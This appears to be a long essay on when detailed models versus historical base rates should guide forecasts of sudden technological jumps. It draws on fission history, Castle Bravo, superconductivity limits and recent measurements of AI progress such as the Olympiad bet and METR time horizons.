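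For a few months, outsiders knew nearly as much about nuclear fission as the experts. The physicist Luis Alvarez learned of the discovery from the *San Francisco Chronicle*. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer at first offered a proof that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he suggested that fission should release neutrons. He was soon talking about bombs. A popular science magazine mentioned explosives on 11 February, but told its readers to discount prophecies that the world might be blown to bits.

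Frisch reasoned that if uranium fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, the world's uranium deposits would no longer exist. He was right about ore in the ground, but his argument did not cover purified uranium arranged among blocks of graphite.

When Szilard asked for secrecy in early February, the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts how another physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked Fermi to explain. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it may kill us.

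Physicists could measure the number of neutrons, and by April 1939 groups in Paris and New York had found that each fission released between 2 and 3.5 on average. The correct figure is about 2.5, so a chain reaction can lose up to 60% of its neutrons and keep going. Suppose Fermi had thought such a result certain if a chain reaction was possible and 20% likely otherwise. The ratio would be 5, and his 10% estimate would have risen to 36%. In fact, he had already reconsidered in March, when the early results came in, and agreed to delay publication.

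The Paris group published its figure in *Nature* on 22 April, where anyone with access to a library could read it. Within a week, British officials were trying to buy up uranium and German officials had held a conference on it. A well-informed person could now conclude that a chain reaction was likely, but not that a bomb was practical. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had suggested that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. He thought separating enough of it "would take the entire efforts of a country".

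Bohr's remark also answers Bensinger's question about who would build the bomb. Building it took a nation because one isotope is scarce, and nobody could have learned that from the history of large projects. The reader who pointed to meteors and volcanoes argued that someone in 1800 could also have guessed that the bomb would take a lot of effort, since people had already tried the easy combinations of ordinary materials without blowing up a city.

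In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, rather than the tons people had assumed. The war had already reduced what physicists elsewhere published, and in mid-1940 American physicists began to withhold their results effectively. An outsider would have seen the same silence whether the research had failed or become secret, so the silence was hardly evidence either way.

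On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago started, controlled and stopped a chain reaction in a pile of natural uranium and graphite. According to Badash and colleagues, this gave confidence that no natural law was likely to rule out a bomb. It didn't show that a bomb would work, because a pile runs on slowed neutrons and a bomb has to release its energy before it blows itself apart. The first test, in New Mexico in July 1945, showed that a bomb would work.

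### Whether the air would burn

The people building the atomic bomb had to ask whether its heat made it dangerous in a way that earlier bombs were not. Fermi had suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion might be hot enough to make light nuclei fuse and release even more energy. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942 where Edward Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others discussed the idea. If a bomb could make deuterium fuse, it might also fuse the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea.

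Oppenheimer took this worry to Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as later saying that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "the ultimate catastrophe".

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report in 1946. It compares two rates. Reactions between nitrogen nuclei heat the air, and the hot electrons radiate that energy away. The air is transparent, so the radiation escapes and does not keep it hot. The reaction can spread only if

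energy produced per second > energy lost per second

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. Their most pessimistic version assumed that every collision between two nuclei caused a reaction, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electron volts. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains at every temperature, but the ratio between them shrank as the air got hotter, falling below three at around 100 billion degrees. Reaching that temperature would take far larger bombs than anyone was then considering, and a further cooling effect would begin once the hot region was large enough.

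The physicists could reach a safe conclusion from incomplete knowledge by replacing each unknown quantity with a value worse than the true one could plausibly be. They still considered further work highly desirable, because the argument was complicated and had no satisfactory experimental basis. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, was so surprised by the brightness and length of the flash at the 1945 test that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

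The calculation supports Bensinger's claim that physics was the right place to look, and it doesn't use the record of earlier explosives. It also fits Shah's view that a sufficiently strong detail outweighs the starting estimate. If the project had stopped at Shah's 5%, it would have run a 5% risk of destroying the world. But the three physicists had a well-tested theory of how nuclei and radiation behave, which the listener in 1800 lacked. Shah's method would at least give that listener a number, whereas Bensinger's would provide a list of things to find out.

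### Whether AI has a comparable detail

Shah saw no reason to think that the human brain is a different kind of thing from a convolutional network, a type of neural network widely used to recognise images. He compared reaching human-level intelligence to building the first bridge longer than ten metres, which is a milestone but no reason to expect anything unusual. He guessed that AGI would involve nothing like new physics, and was more confident of this if AGI arrives soon. That fits his view that AGI would be ordinary AI scaled up, since a short timeline leaves little time to discover a fundamentally different method.

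Bensinger accepted that AGI might turn out to be a bigger version of systems such as GPT-3, or that a long chain of slightly weaker systems might precede it, but he said the evidence for this would have to come from computer science and the study of human thought, not from a hundred facts about telescopes and steam engines. Yudkowsky thought that someone with a textbook from the future would discard GPT-3 and start from an empty file. According to Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's view is that large insights are still missing, while Christiano's is that the image-recognition network AlexNet was already the equivalent of the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

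AI might improve abruptly without anyone discovering a missing insight. One reader imagined copying his 12-year-old self into a computer and giving the copies a thousand years to study the internet and produce useful research. He thought they would probably fail, but that copies of his 19-year-old self might succeed, because they could make better plans and notice when a plan wasn't working. He wasn't sure the results would improve gradually between those ages. If AI has a similar threshold, ordinary training could push it past that threshold. This argument combines a threshold with a feedback loop, so it is strong evidence only if someone can show how strong the loop is or where the threshold lies.

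*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general abilities will improve fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, partly because large jumps have been rare in fields where people try hard to improve something. It adds that this record may not apply after a large enough change of paradigm, which could create new problems and a different rate of progress. The paper predicts that the current approach will continue, because that approach has most of the money and expertise and no mature alternative shows as much promise. It describes a sudden gain from a radically different training technique as unlikely but possible. It also says that many of its safety plans will no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm replaces the present one.

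## When detailed models fail and past cases should count for more

Physicists could dismiss the risk of burning the atmosphere because they had a well-tested theory and used it cautiously. But even in well-understood fields, models sometimes fail when lives depend on them. How much weight earlier cases deserve depends partly on how often such models fail.

### The yield of Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons (megatons) of TNT, with a possible range of 4 to 8, but the bomb released 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

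Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give the usual explanation in *Probing the Improbable*. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the designers overlooked a reaction in which fast neutrons turn the more common kind, lithium-7, into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, call that explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that physicists knew little about the reaction at the time. An estimate of its likelihood published in the month of the test was less than a sixth of the figure Los Alamos reached by July. But modern Los Alamos calculations show that lithium-7 did not add very much to Bravo's yield, and a colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with Livermore's own codes.

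Bates and Chadwick suspect another weakness in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure. They think the real reason may never be fully understood. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) adds that the details of the miscalculation are still classified.

For decades, people drew what was probably the wrong lesson about a forgotten reaction. But forecasters can record how far off a prediction was without knowing why it failed. Bravo was the first of six tests that spring, and the planners revised their estimates for the others after seeing its result.

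| Test | First estimate (megatons) | Revised estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Koon | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 | 5–10 | 6.9 |
| Yankee | 8 (for a different bomb) | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1–3 | 1.7 |

Raising the estimates improved the forecasts for Romeo and Union but made the one for Koon worse. Bravo's error was a poor guide to Koon, a Livermore bomb with a different fault. In Koon's unusual design, neutrons from the first stage heated the fuel of the second too early.

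Koon also shows that a wrong model can predict too much. Bravo is famous because its yield was larger than predicted, while few people remember a bomb that fizzled. A forecaster who collects only famous failures will therefore conclude that models usually predict too little.

The physicists were wrong by a factor of 2.5, but comparisons with earlier explosives would have been less accurate. Bravo weighed about 10.7 tonnes. The same weight of a good chemical explosive, twice as powerful as TNT, would have equalled about 21 tons of TNT. The nearest earlier case was Mike, the hydrogen bomb tested in 1952, which weighed 82 tons and released 10.4 megatons. Scaling Mike's yield by weight gives 1.5 megatons for Bravo. Much of Mike's weight was equipment for keeping its liquid fuel cold, so even a sensible comparison required some physics.

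### A ceiling on superconductivity

In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how metals become superconductors. An electron moving through the metal pulls the surrounding atoms slightly out of place, which attracts another electron, and the resulting pairs all move together. Cartwright (2018), in *Superconductivity*, notes that physicists widely took this theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). But the superconductor behind the 1987 jump worked at 93 kelvin.

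The number 30 is not part of the theory. A stronger interaction between electrons and atoms raises the temperature at which a material superconducts, but it also slows the atoms' vibrations, which lowers it. If the interaction is too strong, the crystal becomes unstable. Each class of materials therefore has a maximum, and calculating it requires figures for the material.

*Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019) gives a maximum of about 25 kelvin for the class that contained the best superconductors of the time. The physicist William McMillan predicted a maximum of 30 to 40 kelvin. According to *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons*, his limit came partly from the materials he had studied. The ceiling was therefore partly a generalisation from a reference class, although it looked like a deduction from physics.

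Vitaly Ginzburg and his associates criticised a related argument at the time by Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson, who had put the likely limit even lower. Cohen later accepted the criticism, but Anderson never did, according to *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (2025). Most physicists still believed in a ceiling of 30 to 40 kelvin when the new materials appeared.

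Those materials were copper oxides, which seem to work by a different mechanism, so the calculation may not have applied to them. But it was wrong even about ordinary superconductors. In 2015 physicists found that hydrogen sulphide superconducts at 203 kelvin under enormous pressure, apparently by the mechanism described in 1957.

Sadovskii (2021), in *Limits of Eliashberg Theory and Bounds for Superconducting Transition Temperature*, concludes that the mechanism does not impose the significant limit on transition temperature that people had believed in. He adds that theorists predicted record temperatures for several other hydrogen compounds, and that experiments confirmed some of these predictions. Physicists applied the theory successfully to specified compounds, but did badly when they used it to set a limit for materials nobody had made.

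Extrapolating the record temperature would not have helped. The record had stood at 23.3 kelvin since 1973, according to the American Physical Society. The first superconductor, found in 1911, worked at 4.2 kelvin. At the average pace from 1911 to 1973, the record would have reached about 28 kelvin by 1987. McKelvey, in *Understanding Superconductivity*, recalls asking Bernd Matthias, a discoverer of several leading superconductors, when physicists might pass 77 kelvin. Matthias, who had just given a lecture on how slowly the record was rising, answered that they were "unlikely to see forty Kelvins during our lifetimes".

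The trend and the theory supported the same wrong forecast. Agreement between two methods is reassuring only if one could have failed without the other, and here both depended on the metals and alloys people had already tried. Bravo also went beyond what its designers had tested, because it used a new solid fuel.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and his colleagues point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Write X for the event and A for the argument being sound. The overall probability is then

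P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives a jump a probability of one in a million, and a forecaster is 99% sure that the model is sound. If it is unsound, she falls back on a base rate of 5%. Her probability is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05%. This is some 500 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the model is wrong. Changing the model's figure to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

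This limits how far any detail about a new system can move a forecaster's estimate, because she has to trust the model that makes the detail important. The table shows the most extreme estimates she can reach if she falls back on 5% whenever the model is wrong.

| Chance that the model is sound | Probability if the model makes a jump impossible | Probability if the model makes a jump certain |
|---|---|---|
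| 50% | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 99.05% |

To reach a 90% probability of a jump, she must be at least 89% sure of the model, however certain its prediction. If the model instead predicts no jump and she is 99% sure of it, the odds against a jump can lengthen from 19 to 1 to about 2,000 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 105. Adding detail within the model cannot take her past that limit.

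The correction matters much less for moderate probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of a jump at 30%, and a forecaster is 90% sure of the model and would estimate 5% if it were wrong. Her combined estimate is 27.5%, close to the model's. Ord and his colleagues therefore recommend the formula mainly for disasters that an argument concludes are extremely unlikely, where correcting almost any mistake in the argument would raise the estimate.

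Defenders of continuity also have to allow for error, because their claim that competition makes jumps rare is itself a model. Rohin Shah put the chance of a very large jump in AI well below 5% before considering that his whole view might be mistaken. Suppose his view implied 1%, he was 80% sure of it, and he would give a jump 20% if it were wrong. The overall figure would be 4.8%, and five-sixths of that would come from the chance that his view was wrong.

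### What to believe if the argument fails

The hardest number to choose is the probability of X if the argument is unsound. A base rate is convenient but not always right. The physicists who calculated Bravo's yield made a serious mistake, yet they were right that it would be vastly more powerful than any chemical bomb. Someone who heard only that their calculation contained an error should not have estimated the yield from the record of gunpowder and TNT instead.

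A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. Before a new particle collider started up in New York, physicists studied whether it might produce a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. They reasoned from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in space, that the risk was below two in a billion per year.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument five years after the collider started running. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because people will always find that their own planet has survived, however many others are destroyed. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion, so the gap had not made the collider look safer than it was.

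The same gap affects base rates. People can't learn how often planets are destroyed by counting how often their own has been, because they can only count if it has survived. Records of smaller events, such as past jumps in technology, are much less misleading because people survive to record them.

A critic might say that the formula makes every action dangerous, since any argument that dropping a pencil is safe could also be flawed. Ord and his colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to destroy the world. The reply works because there is no reason to expect more harm from one choice than from the other. It doesn't apply when there is already a plausible mechanism for harm or a record of similar cases.

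### How often arguments are unsound

The forecaster also needs to estimate how likely her model is to be sound. One way is to check how often similar arguments have failed, so past cases matter even when she relies on a model.

Ord and his colleagues collected rough figures on error rates. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1% to 2% of the drugs they administer. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

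Some of these figures count rounding errors, which rarely overturn a conclusion, and others count retractions, which miss many seriously flawed papers. The figures come mostly from medicine and from work that somebody had checked. A forecaster's theory about a machine that nobody has built has usually been checked less, so she would need a good reason to be 99% confident in it.

A forecaster can check the general theory, the model of the particular case, and the arithmetic separately. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. If the forecaster is 95% sure of her theory, 90% sure that she has applied it properly, and 99% sure of the arithmetic,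 she should be about 85% sure of the whole argument.

Pessimistic inputs, such as those in the nitrogen calculation, protect against bad measurements but not against a wrong theory. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion gives better protection. If each argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000, and the 0.05% in the earlier example falls to about 0.0006%.

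The safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, used this approach for microscopic black holes. It argued that they would evaporate. If they didn't, other physics suggested they would stay electrically charged, in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed any danger. If that argument also failed, the continued existence of certain dense stars showed that the holes could only grow slowly.

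### Evidence from repeated predictions

Some of the best-known figures on the value of past cases come from large construction projects. *The outside view*, an online textbook chapter, summarises Bent Flyvbjerg's findings on these projects. Cost forecasts were typically out by 44% for railways, 33% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts of demand for new railways were typically 51% too high.

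If planners expect a railway to cost £1 billion and similar railways have cost 44% more than planned, a better estimate is £1.44 billion. This correction keeps the planners' detailed work, which is the only reason to expect £1 billion instead of £10 billion, and adjusts it for how far such work usually falls short. But an average overrun is a poor guide to the worst cases. Planners have made such corrections for the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail, and both still opened years late and well over budget.

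How people choose the past cases also matters. The chapter describes a study of private equity investments by Dan Lovallo and colleagues (2012), in which an outside view predicted better than a few analogies familiar to the investor. An investor who remembers two similar deals has probably remembered unusual ones.

People often ignore a base rate even when they are told what it is. In an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan (2004), participants chose between a treatment for an invented disease and an alternative that worked half the time. They also read a story about one patient.

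| Success rate of the treatment | Chose it after a story of success | Chose it after a story of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 39% |
| 30% | 78% | 7% |

The participants should have given one patient's story very little weight, since they already knew the success rate. But nobody can tell forecasters of a new technology the true rate of jumps for systems like it.

Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of formulas since the 1950s. William Grove and colleagues reviewed this research and found that formulas usually predict at least as well as clinicians. But the formulas use details about each patient, such as test scores and medical history. The result therefore supports combining details by a fixed rule tested on many earlier patients, rather than ignoring the details.

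Forecasting tournaments provide a third kind of evidence. In a contest sponsored by American intelligence agencies, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues gave some forecasters a short training course, and these forecasters did better than untrained ones. The course taught them to look for comparison classes, but also to average several estimates and watch for common biases, so we can't credit the improvement to comparison classes alone.

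Even experts on the outside view can apply it wrongly. The chapter reprints an example by Lovallo and Kahneman in which an executive expects a film to earn $95 million, similar films earn $40 million on average, and the correlation between his forecasts and the results is 0.6. They correct his forecast to $62 million, using a formula that would make an executive who was always right predict $40 million for every film. As in Kahneman and Tversky's editor example, a correlation of 0.6 should move the forecast 0.6 of the way from the average to his guess, which gives $73 million.

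### Applying this to something new

Researchers can measure how wrong people usually are about railways, patients and tournament questions, and in which direction, because there are many similar cases of each with known outcomes. They cannot do this for the behaviour of a system that is the first of its kind.

Past cases can still help answer some questions about a first-of-its-kind system. Lovallo and Kahneman discuss a manager who is planning a chemical plant with an untried process. They suggest that other plants with untried processes may be a better guide than existing plants that make the same product. The class of first attempts can be large, and it is useful for predicting delays and costs because those depend on how people plan, but it would not have revealed the yield of a hydrogen bomb.

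Past cases deserve more weight when they are numerous and the forecaster can explain why they resemble the new one. If five of a hundred well-chosen technologies jumped, the sampling error on the 5% rate is about two percentage points, compared with about five if one of twenty did. More cases do not help if the new system differs from them in the respect that matters, as Koon did.

A model deserves more weight when it has passed many tests that it could have failed. Under Laplace's rule, someone who knew nothing else about a model would need 98 correct predictions in a row to be 99% sure of the next one. The tests also have to resemble the new use. The physics of ballistic flight had passed many such tests before 1957, so an observer was right to trust it over the slow upward trend in plane speeds. But physicists applied the ceiling on superconducting temperatures to new kinds of materials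 after it had passed tests only on familiar ones.

Incentives affect both methods. A company that wants permission to build a railway gains from a low estimate, and a past average can correct for that because earlier companies had the same motive. Ord and his colleagues suspect a similar bias in risk assessment, where the people running an experiment want it to be safe and protesters want it to be dangerous. They suggest that one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the teams criticise each other's work in turn. Bias can easily affect the choice of past cases too, so the second team should also challenge that choice.

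Feedback can make up for a lack of past cases if it comes early enough. The planners of the 1954 tests learned of Bravo's error within hours and had five more bombs to test in the next eleven weeks. A forecaster who predicts a single event decades away may never get a second attempt. Ord and his colleagues recommend checking whether a theory of rare disasters also predicts the right number of smaller, more common ones. Similarly, people who hold a theory of AI can say what it implies about next year's systems, whether the theory implies a huge jump or steady progress.

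## How forecasts of AI progress have tested the default

In their 2021 exchanges, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement about what AI would be able to do by a specific date. They settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils, by 2025. Other forecasters gave odds on the same event, and several groups have since measured AI's progress often enough to compare it with a trend.

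### The Olympiad bet

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems with proofs. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold standard at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the year's hardest problem, usually the sixth.

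Christiano worked out in advance how much credit he and Yudkowsky would each deserve. Yudkowsky's probability of an AI winning gold was 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold would favour Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

AI approached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in stages. By April 2024, one system could solve 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than a typical gold medallist. That July, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver standard, though people had to translate the problems into a formal language first. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI noted that no AI had yet matched a gold medallist but that AI performance was already high.

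In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results at the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI's experimental model worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had required a credible public announcement and enough fully correct answers to earn gold without partial credit. He confirmed the result. Both systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth, so his doubts about the hardest problem were correct.

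A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. She would need seven independent results like this in a row to be 99% sure of him. Even that ratio holds only if each man's figure expressed his wider view of AI, which is doubtful. Yudkowsky had spent less time on his estimate than Christiano, and one commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have given a figure above 16%. Christiano was uneasy about this, and would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the unusual opinion.

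Christiano also explained beforehand why the bet was weak evidence about continuity. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in theorem-proving programs, and those programs had little economic importance. His argument for smooth progress applies to crowded, valuable fields. Even so, he said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that AI progress depended more on engineering effort and social facts than on steadily making models larger.

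The result showed that AI had become good at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, but not that it had improved in a jump, since a system had reached silver level a year earlier.

### The same event in a tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of those 38 were about results that AI systems later achieved.

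| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, since language models improving faster than either group expected could alone explain all of them. The true ratio is therefore much smaller than the product of the four ratios, which favours the specialists by about 65 to 1.

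Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The lesson from AI, to trust whoever predicts the most change, would have worked badly on carbon capture. Specialists in climate technology also expected more change than superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

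The tournament's best evidence for a default prior of continuity is that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat trend extrapolation. However, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that never predicts a dramatic event will score well on such questions whether or not it works for a new technology.

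### Ahead of the trend at Go

Before the Olympiad, the main test case was the board game Go. Yudkowsky thought the success of DeepMind's AlphaGo program should have surprised people with Christiano's views. In the 2021 exchanges, Christiano estimated how far ahead of trend DeepMind's work had been.

Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano adjusted somewhat for extra computing power and for ratings that exaggerate the strength of programs trained against themselves, and estimated the lead at about ten years.

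AlphaGo's advance is on the border of a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard. Christiano thought it happened because so few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had looked back and found a measure on which the result seemed predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The case fits Christiano's claim about neglected fields, but it also shows that a well-funded group can enter such a field and advance it by a decade.

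### The length of the tasks AI can do

Since 2025 the best-known measure of AI progress has been the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define it as the time people typically need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each model attempt them. It fits a curve that can be written as

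P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 1/2. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that h describes how hard a task is, not how long a model works on it.

In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR revised the set of tasks in January 2026 (METR, 2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

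| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for the period since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, for the period since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, for the period since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | About 110 days | 10-fold |

The rate of progress has clearly risen, though how much depends on the tasks and the starting date. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper.

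Extending the 2019 trend from March 2025, when the horizon was about an hour, would have given a forecast of about nine hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, so the forecast was too low by a factor of three. The error looks much smaller when measured in time. Going from 1 hour to 27 requires 4.75 doublings, which would have taken about 31 months at the old rate but took 20, so AI was about 11 months ahead of the old trend.

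AI Impacts would not count this as even a moderate jump, but hardly anything could meet its threshold of ten years of progress at the old rate. Ten years is nearly 19 doublings, which would take a model from a one-hour horizon to one of about 400,000 hours, or 200 years of full-time work.

Forecasts based on detailed arguments about AI have sometimes been less accurate than extrapolations of the trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have produced an eight-hour time horizon by August. METR initially estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps.

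The web post *METR Time Horizons* has so far made the opposite mistake. In early 2026 it put growth at about tenfold a year. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizable part of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but the November estimate was still tenfold.

### Whether the curve is as smooth as it looks

The slope of METR's trend is more reliable than the individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long would double every model's horizon without changing the slope. However, the people METR timed may have been more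 skilled on the harder tasks, which could change the slope.

Individual models are also hard to measure precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap of more than a year of progress even at the recent rate. Nobody could use one such measurement to confirm or rule out a jump of several months.

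Some observers thought that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that METR measured in May 2026, had broken the trend. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was not far off the trend on a broader index of abilities, and that success half the time is a low standard. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but that including Anthropic's internal models makes it look like a general speed-up.

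A more basic difficulty is that equal steps on the chart may not be equal improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model improving at a steady pace would appear to speed up between 3 and 30 minutes.

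Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say whether a new model was a big leap. If he is right, "AI is improving smoothly" has no definite meaning as a claim about general ability. The objection doesn't apply to forecasts about a named test, such as "the horizon will pass 100 hours by a certain date", which can turn out true or false even if each additional hour doesn't represent the same gain in ability.

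### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about measures that create jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tests, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

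Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often produced the effect. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the test gives credit only if all are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
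|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues used scores that gave partial credit, many of the apparent jumps became smooth curves. They also used a strict enough score to make jumps appear in models that process images.

This answered people who took a sharp rise in a test score as proof of a sudden change inside the model. Sharp rises can still matter. A bank can't use a program that gets only nine digits of an account number right, so the strict score is the one that matters to the bank. The smooth score is more useful for predicting when the strict score will rise, just as the multiplication factor k is useful for predicting when a chain reaction will sustain itself.

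### A measure with almost no past

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents produce work at least as good as a professional's on real freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

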